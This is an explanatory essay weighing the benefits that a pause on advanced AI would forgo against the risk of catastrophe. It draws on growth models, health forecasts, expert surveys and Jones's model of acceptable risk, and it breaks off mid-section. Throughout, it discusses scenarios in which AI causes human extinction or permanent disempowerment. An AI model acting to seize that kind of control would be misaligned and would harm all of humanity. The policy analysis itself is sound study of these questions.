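# Pausing or accelerating advanced AI: weighing the forgone benefits against the risk of catastrophe

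## What are the choices, and how can they be compared?

The debate over pausing or accelerating advanced AI is about how fast, and on what conditions, people should build machines that match or surpass them at most cognitive work. Several leading companies aim for superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all such work. Supporters of rapid development expect large gains in income, health and lifespan. Critics fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A delay postpones or forgoes the gains, while haste may raise the chance of catastrophe. Many people in the field both expect the gains and fear the catastrophe, so the dispute is largely about how to weigh one against the other.

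### From a global ban to full speed

The strictest proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a binding worldwide moratorium on developing AI beyond a set capability. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). It would also require states to move every cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored facilities. An international council could exempt uses such as medical technology by a two-thirds vote.

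The limit is tight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's fuller version of such a deal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much computation. The paper says the halt may last for decades and concedes that it would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and give up America's technological lead. The ban's backers do not oppose the technology as such. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes, for himself and his co-author on the book, that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

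The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But a binding halt until stated conditions are met is a moratorium in the ordinary sense. The halt could last two years or fifty, because the statement sets no test for when a consensus counts as broad.

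The same institute had asked for much less in March 2023, when its open letter urged laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. This was a pause, meaning a halt intended to be temporary, and the laboratories did not observe it. A signatory of the 2025 statement, writing in Asia Times, distinguished the new demand for a global ban from the earlier call for a pause.

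Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. They want slowing down to be an option, and they think competition now prevents any company or country from doing it alone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to start slowing down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, finds this too weak. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then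 negotiating an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail, Lifland would have developers resume as slowly as they can without losing. The group's own plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Acceleration means developing advanced AI as fast as is feasible, or removing what slows it. One humanitarian argument for it is that people are dying now of diseases that superintelligence might cure, so delay means more deaths. (Yudkowsky was an accelerationist for several years before he concluded that alignment, making an AI pursue what its makers intend, does not happen automatically.) Another argument is distrust of whoever would have the power to slow AI down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made this argument against Amodei's call for a legal speed limit, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*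 (2026). He objects that nobody has explained how to align the officials who would control the kill switch, and that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let the incumbents shut out competitors.

By the start of December 2026, some laboratories had gone further than legislators in limiting AI development. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI, which paused work on most of its capable models in September, now argues for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Google has kept releasing models, and Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. In Washington, a legal limit on development is still a proposal. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* judged safety legislation more likely after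 sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections, but it described lawmakers negotiating export controls on AI chips, which affect China more than they affect American laboratories.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. The opportunity cost of a delay is the benefits that people would have had in the meantime. The opportunity cost of a launch is the safer launch that might have been possible later.

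In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that humanity must choose between "different risky trajectories". Without superintelligence, 170,000 people would continue to die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and dangers from other powerful technologies would remain and probably grow. On his account, the choice differs from Russian roulette, to which critics often liken AI development, because someone who refuses to pull the trigger walks away unharmed.

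He proposes a different analogy, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Untreated, the patient can expect to live several more months. The risk of a fatal event on any one day is small, but it rises over time and accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, it brings many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much weight they give to future years, how much better life would be after surgery, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

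The patient analogy shows that declining treatment can do harm, but not how likely the treatment is to succeed. Yudkowsky thinks the odds are dreadful. He grants that delay would otherwise lead to more deaths, but argues that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". He also thinks the patient has other treatments, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrowly focused medical AI and the preservation of brains for later revival. Brain preservation is as speculative as anything Bostrom hopes for. The other treatments are real, though nobody knows whether they would come soon enough for people who are old today.

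Consent is a harder problem for the analogy. A heart patient decides for themselves, whereas a handful of companies are deciding for everyone. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has asked the dying or their families. Nobody has asked them about a ban either. The closest evidence is a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on this issue, and the published summary does not show whether respondents had the medical benefits in mind.

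Scher and colleagues reject the gamble. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that even this is unacceptable because societies impose stringent safeguards on risks hundreds of times less likely and with far fewer deaths at stake, as in the nuclear industry. This is a good argument about consistency, but it depends on there being a safe alternative, as there is for the roulette player. If a regulator refuses a nuclear power station, electricity can come from elsewhere, but people disagree about whether humanity can get the benefits of superintelligence another way, or later.

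### The tools of the comparison

Expected value is the average outcome, with each possibility weighted by its probability. In one of Bostrom's modest cases, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would raise that to 60. If the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is 0.9 × 60 = 54 years, which is still more than the 40 years without a launch. The two options are equal when the risk is one in three, because two-thirds of 60 is 40. This is the risk cutoff, the probability of catastrophe above which launching has the lower expected value.

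Risks that continue over time are measured with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that death or catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding monthly hazards overstates the total risk, because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened. Under a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−ht), and the chance of catastrophe by then is 1 − e^(−ht). A hazard of 1% a month gives 1 − e^(−0.12) over a year, or about 11%, compared with 12% from adding. Over ten years, the formula gives about 70%, while adding gives an impossible 120%. The average wait for the event is 1/h, so a remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5% a year.

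Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, Bostrom's middle case, a year of life 40 years from now counts for about 30% of a year today. The discount rate should reflect only impatience. The hazard rate already includes the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, so raising the discount rate to allow for that chance would count it twice.

Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Accepting and declining the toss give the same expected years of life, so something besides expected years must matter to them. Economists model this with a risk-aversion parameter, γ, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. In the standard formula, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone whose consumption is c. If γ is 1, a person ten times richer values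 that dollar one-tenth as much; if γ is 2, one-hundredth as much. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that an extra thousand dollars is worth a great deal to the poor and less to the rich. A high γ therefore reduces the value of AI-driven growth but leaves the loss of life as large as before. Bostrom applies the same kind of curve to years of life.

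To compare money with lives, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay to reduce the risk of death, per expected death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes small risks. At the same rate, each person would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, which most people could never do, so applying a figure from road safety to extinction needs a separate argument.

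The surgery analogy illustrates the difference between state risk and step risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in a condition, like the risk from the patient's heart disease. Step risk comes from the move to a new capability, however quickly people make it, like the risk from the operation. If dangers other than AI carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and launching superintelligence carries a single risk of 5%, then waiting fifty years exposes the world to a risk of about 5% from the other dangers, roughly the same as the risk from the launch. Waiting reduces step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer, for example through safety research.

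The comparison also depends on whose lives are counted. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone chooses, count. On the impersonal view, possible future people also count, even if their existence depends on the choice. As a crude example, about 62 million people die during a year's delay, at 170,000 deaths a day. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, but the year's safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the 8 billion people alive, that reduction saves 80 million expected lives, modestly more than the 62 million lost. If 800 billion possible future people are also counted, it saves about 8 billion expected lives, and the 62 million deaths make little difference to the comparison. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later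 work.

### Four quantities

Every comparison depends on the size of the gain, the size of the risk, how fast waiting lowers the risk, and how much is lost by waiting. Writers on the subject disagree about all four. Jones works through an optimistic forecast of 10% annual growth, which would multiply incomes more than fiftyfold in 40 years, while Bostrom measures the gain in centuries of added life. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost certain death from any advanced AI built with present methods. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the comparison to dice with fixed odds.

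If Amodei is right about that, much depends on how quickly careful work reduces the danger, and Lifland disagrees with him on this. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks that getting the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

The losses from waiting include deaths, forgone income, state risk and whatever rivals do in the meantime. They also depend on how dangerous the launch is. The 62 million people who die during a year's delay would have had to survive the launch to benefit from it. If the launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the delay would deprive them of only a 50% chance of rescue, and the expected loss would fall to 31 million lives. At the odds Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it falls almost to zero, so they can share Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence and still see almost no loss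 in delaying it.

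## How large are the forgone gains and the risk thought to be?

Economists' estimates of the gain differ by a factor of several hundred. On the lowest estimate, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, and a year's delay would have no noticeable effect. On the highest, it adds more than twenty points, and a year's delay would cost about a quarter of income. Guesses about the chance of catastrophe vary even more.

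### Growth in output

The low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. He estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for a little under 5% of the economy's tasks within the decade, and that this would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.7%. The method suits a tool that makes existing work cheaper, but it largely leaves out AI that does research. Acemoglu also took his cost savings from studies of early chatbots, so the estimate is now mostly of historical interest.

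At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that growth could approach 20–30% a year once machines do every economically valuable task better than people. At present an economy can build more computers, but the supply of people needed to work alongside them limits growth. If computers and robots could do all the work, output could grow as fast as the stock of computing power. The 20–30% figure comes from the historical pace of Moore's law. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other equipment never limit growth, which is generous, since they also list the electricity grid, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation as possible constraints.

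The two pictures differ most on research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to outdo all previous technological revolutions because it may automate AI research itself, with each generation of systems helping to build the next. The same loop could extend to the rest of science. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, imagines billions of virtual research assistants that run a hundred times faster than people and invent better chips, robots and medicines.

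Bottlenecks are the main objection. Suppose a laboratory's work splits into ten tasks of equal size, all of them essential. If AI does nine of them at no cost, the whole staff can move to the tenth, and the laboratory produces ten times as much. Output can't rise further until AI takes over the tenth task too. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is a hundredfold increase. The limit set by human labour disappears only when AI does all of the work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve, however good people become at everything else.

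In Jones's formula, the growth rate of ideas settles at (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ) as long as research still needs people. g_S is growth in the number of researchers, g_C is the boost from continuing automation, and φ measures how far past discoveries make new ones easier (if positive) or harder (if negative). g_C equals θ/(1 − σ), where θ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ, which is below 1, measures how readily one task can stand in for another. For illustration, take σ = 0.5 and φ = −1. If θ doubles from 1% to 2% a year, g_C rises from 2% to 4%, and ideas grow one percentage point faster, which would be a large gain by historical standards but not explosive growth.

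If machines do every research task, the yearly flow of new ideas becomes K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines and A is the stock of ideas. The stock of ideas then grows at the rate K × A^(φ−1). A richer economy builds more machines, and if K rises in step with A, the growth rate is proportional to A^φ. Growth then keeps getting faster if φ is above zero, but nobody knows whether it is. The United States has needed ever more researchers to keep income growing at a steady rate. That is hard to reconcile with a φ close to 1, but φ could still be positive or negative.

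Past growth supports those who doubt that AI will bring large gains. Jones observes that automation has been going on for 150 years, and that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year throughout, even with the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and AI may only do the same for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, though electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy.

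Recent forecasts are much nearer the low end. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts about the American economy up to 2050. The median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official and private forecasts. The respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario an average 14% chance of being the closest match to reality, according to a summary of the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that ran the study. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast is 3.5% growth, which would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than 2.5% growth would. AI experts expect 5.3% by 2050 in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

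These numbers are strikingly low for a world where AI can match highly competent chief executives and robots can work in any home faster and more reliably than people. Few tasks would still require people. To forecast only 3.5% growth, an economist must believe that regulation, slow adoption, energy or a shortage of physical capital will hold growth down for decades. That may well be right. But Karger and colleagues find that the disagreement comes mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it will arrive. Evidence of fast technical progress therefore does little to settle the disagreement. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, estimates that reality is moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted, and an economist could accept that estimate and still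 forecast 3.5% growth.

### The cost of one year's delay in income

Suppose advanced AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the case Jones uses to work out how much risk of extinction people should accept, and a moratorium delays the change by a year. Without the delay, income after t years is e^(0.10t) times what it is today. With the delay, income grows at 2% for the first year and at 10% after that, so it is e^(0.02) × e^(0.10(t−1)), or e^(0.10t − 0.08), times what it is today. The delay therefore multiplies income by e^(−0.08), or 0.923, which leaves it about 7.7% lower for as long as the fast growth lasts. People reach any given income about ten months later. A ten-year delay would leave income 55% lower.

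The fast growth will presumably end at some point. Suppose it lasts 25 years and then falls back to 2%, because people have exploited what the new technology has to offer. The delayed economy also gets 25 fast years, but starts a year later. It keeps growing at 10% for a year after the other economy slows down, and by the end of that year it has caught up completely. The loss is then 7.7% of income for about a quarter of a century. If growth instead settles at 4%, the gap narrows to 2% and stays there.

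In all these cases, if a delay shifts the whole path of AI-driven growth by one year, the proportional gap in income at any moment depends only on how much extra growth AI contributed over the previous year. The loss would persist after growth returned to normal only under some further condition, such as the boom ending on a fixed date regardless of when it began. For example, if a war in 2050 stopped the fast growth, an economy that had started a year late would permanently lose a year of it.

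The table applies the rule to the forecasts above, taking 2% as the growth rate without advanced AI.

| Forecast | Annual growth with AI | Income lost through a one-year delay, while the growth lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 2.07% | 0.07% |
| Median economist, rapid scenario (Forecasting Research Institute) | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Median AI expert, rapid scenario (Morningstar) | 5.3% | 3.2% |
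| Jones's thought experiment | 10% | 7.7% |
| Growiec and Prettner, full automation | 20–30% | 16–24% |

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the delay changes only the date. The loss would be smaller if existing models stayed in use during the pause, because businesses would go on learning to use them. If that alone raised growth to 3% during the pause, the loss in Jones's case would fall from 7.7% to 6.8%.

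Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, bases an argument against pausing on the explosive-growth models. He reasons that if AI can replace human labour, growth will rise tenfold or more and AI will be responsible for nearly all of it. Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology in general and make an exception only for AI. Barnett replies that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies as well.

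The comparison is good if growth will be explosive. If the median economist is right, AI will add a percentage point or two to growth, and most progress will still come from elsewhere. Much also depends on what a pause forbids. A ban on developing AI beyond a set capability is like a ban on building generators above a certain size that lets existing generators keep running and factories keep buying electric motors. One reply to Barnett is that adapting the models of 2027 to robotics would by itself lift growth above 5%. Barnett is sceptical and points out that limits on AI chips, the most prominent way to enforce a pause, would also slow robotics.

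### Health and lifespan

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known statement of the hope that AI will speed up medical progress. He predicted that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. He argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that AI would make such discoveries much faster by acting as many more and better scientists. But Amodei is an AI executive, and his forecast has no precedent to test it against. Experiments on living things also take time, even for very capable scientists.

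Clinical trials are the most obvious source of delay, since a new drug usually spends years in human trials and most candidates fail. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly. He is partly right, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works. But a large effect does not help when the outcome is slow to appear. Researchers cannot show within two years that a treatment gives 60-year-olds another twenty years of life. They would have to persuade regulators to accept a substitute, such as a marker in the blood, and such markers sometimes improve in patients who live no longer.

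The newest forecasts are more modest than Amodei's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that its panel associates rapid AI progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate. Ten more years of life for everyone would be an enormous benefit, but it is half the twenty extra years in Bostrom's modest case and far short of the centuries in his more hopeful ones.

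Only the deaths that AI would have prevented count as losses from delay, so the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which supporters of speed often cite, overstates the loss by including everyone who dies. Many people now die because they are too poor or live too far from a hospital to get treatments that already exist, and new discoveries will not save them unless the treatments also reach them. AI also has no obvious way to prevent war. If AI medicine eventually prevented a quarter of all deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 15 million preventable deaths, out of the 62 million deaths in a year. If it prevented a million deaths a year, the delay would result in a million, or less than 2% of the total.

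Preventing a death only postpones it. Someone whom a new drug saves from a heart attack at 85 may die of cancer at 88. Years of life gained are therefore a better measure than deaths prevented. By that measure, slowing ageing, if anyone can do it, is worth far more than curing one disease of old age.

The number of lives lost to a pause in AI depends partly on whether drug trials are limited by time or by capacity. If every new drug must spend ten years in testing, a one-year pause still delays each drug by a year, so the number of lives lost is the same as it would be without testing. Those lives are lost in the eleventh year, when the drug would otherwise have been available, and most people who die during the pause itself would have died anyway. If instead hospitals can run only so many trials at once, and more promising drugs are already waiting than they can test, a year without new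 candidates does little harm, and money for trials would save more lives than faster AI.

### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its newest results in September 2026. For these, it had written in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. On the general question about extreme risk, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

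*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the general question from the 2023 survey, which was about the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. A respondent who answered 10% may have had in mind a world in which everyone survives but machines make all the important decisions. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not kill eight billion people. Treating 10% as the chance that everyone dies may therefore overstate the expected deaths.

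Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

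The forecasts do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. AI might make little progress by 2030 because the technology turns out to be difficult, in which case dangerous systems may be a long way off whatever governments do. The forecasters did not consider the different case of a government holding back a technology it could easily build. Optimists and pessimists among them did agree that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This supports the idea that more time helps, but it does not establish how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

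A third group of experts used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results on current trends. The researchers counted a result as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A cyberattack that killed no one would therefore qualify if its losses were large enough. The researchers warn against adding the 18 probabilities together because the categories overlap.

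People who work on AI often give higher numbers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without naming a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes all three estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by computer scientists ranging from Yann LeCun's, at under 0.01%, to Roman Yampolskiy's, at 99.9%.

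### How much the estimates are worth

Forecasts of human extinction are weak evidence, mainly because nobody can check them. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and over the years can find out how often a forecast of 10% comes true. No one has such a record for human extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

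Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answer a lot. In a different part of the AI Impacts survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. The two outcomes are nearly the same, yet the answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain why. Given this inconsistency, respondents' views on whether AI will kill everyone deserve at least as much caution as their views on when it will arrive.

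Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the questions are slanted as well. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He objects that many of them take the perspective of people who already fear AI, and that some tell respondents to assume machines will outperform humans at every task. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked the question in four different ways in 2023 and got a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. This shows that the answers do not depend on a single wording, but it does not address Dietterich's complaint about the survey as a whole or show what the people who declined would have said.

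With a response rate of 10%, the survey's result may depend heavily on who chose to answer. Researchers who find the subject silly may ignore the invitation, which would raise the average. Those at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented, and because some of them are very worried, this could lower it. In an extreme case of selection, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, and its median was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers in 2023. Selection also affects interviews with company insiders. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed 22 current and former laboratory employees it found through its own contacts, and concedes that safety staff are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých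 AI laboratoří*.

Averages also hide the lack of consensus. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Averaging the two figures gives about 10%, which doesn't represent either group's view.

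Most of these numbers are also hard to use in deciding on a pause because they are overall probabilities, which already include a guess about what governments and companies will do. Someone who expects a strict treaty in 2028 may answer 5% even if they put the risk without one at 30%. It would be a serious mistake to read that 5% as a reason to go ahead without a treaty. Williams avoids this problem by stating the condition his estimate assumes, but few others do. A decision needs two estimates from the same person, the risk of launching now and the risk of launching after a delay, and surveys hardly ever collect both.

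All this is a reason for caution about precise numbers, but not for treating the risk as zero. Half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. The institute's panel of experts, asked a stricter question in a different way, also gave 10% for this century if progress is rapid. Unreliable surveys can be too low as well as too high, so a critic who wants to dismiss the danger needs an argument about AI, not only doubts about the surveys.

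### What speed and what risk people want

Researchers who take the danger seriously do not necessarily want to slow down. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Only 9% wanted a much slower pace, up from 5%. Support for safety research was much broader, with 72% wanting more of it.

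Opinion may have shifted since then. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% said that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, and 48.5% expected AI to be fairly or very good for humanity in the long run (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same survey, with those who want a complete stop included. A sample of 103 is too small to prove a trend, and Cybernews asked a different question from AI Impacts. The survey also took place a month after the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had put extinction in the headlines.

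The American public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025, 53% thought AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

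That 53% is hard to interpret. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 35% chance that AI would, by 2050, cause a single event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 62%. The 53% and the 35% come from different groups of ordinary Americans answering different questions, but anyone who expects AI to destroy humanity in the next few decades should also expect it to kill at least 50 people. So "somewhat likely" probably means something closer to "I can imagine it" than to a probability above one half.

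Polls on speed have a similar weakness. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that 83% of Americans favour regulating or slowing AI development, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. That question combines two policies, and many people may want regulation without wanting slower development. The same group also found that 65% think American companies should pace their development even if China does not agree to do the same. This result is more informative because it suggests that people support slowing down even when it could put American companies at a disadvantage.

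None of these answers shows how much risk people would accept. Someone who would tolerate a 5% chance of disaster but believes the chance is 20% will ask for a slowdown, and so will someone who would tolerate no risk at all. To find out, researchers would have to ask about both the danger and the reward, such as a cure for most cancers at a 1% chance of extinction, and then vary the numbers.

Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger compulsory safety measures, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Regulators can use these standards to decide when to demand that someone make a technology safer. But the standards were not made for a technology that might also add ten years to everybody's life, and they contain no figure for how many of those years a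 given reduction in risk is worth.

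## How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

Economists can use what people already pay to avoid danger to infer how much risk they would accept in return for faster growth. The best-known calculation, in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), puts the highest acceptable risk of extinction anywhere from about 2% to more than 90%, depending mainly on how fast extra consumption loses its value and on whether AI also lengthens lives.

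The working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets out the steps in full. The exercise can show which assumptions change the answer, and by how much. Jones does not claim to settle whether anyone should shut AI down, and he calls the yearly risks he uses "completely made up".

### How long to leave the AI running

Suppose people can switch on an advanced AI and leave it on for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so it ends at e^(gT) times its starting level. Each year carries a chance δ of extinction, so humanity survives the whole run with probability e^(−δT). If humanity survives, consumption stays at its final level for ever after the AI is switched off. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare, chooses T. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

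One more year of running the AI raises all later consumption by g, but carries a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, the planner needs to know the value of a year of life in years of consumption, which Jones calls v. The expected loss from another year is δ × v, so the planner should stop when δ × v = g, or v = g/δ.

In the United States, v, the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption, is about 6. The value of a statistical life is around $10 million, and a 40-year-old might live for 40 more years, so each year is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is worth more than people spend in it because most of what they buy, especially food and shelter, is worth far more to them than it costs.

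Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. At today's consumption, v is 6, so another year of AI brings an expected loss worth 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%, and the planner continues. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra goods matter less to them. The planner stops when v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so the planner never uses AI.

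How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the risk-aversion parameter. When γ is 1 (log utility), v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. For v to reach 10, ln c must be 4, so consumption must rise about 55-fold. At 10% annual growth, that takes 40 years. The probability that humanity survives those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction.

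When γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The AI runs for 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. When γ is 3, it runs for 2.4 years, with a risk of 2%.

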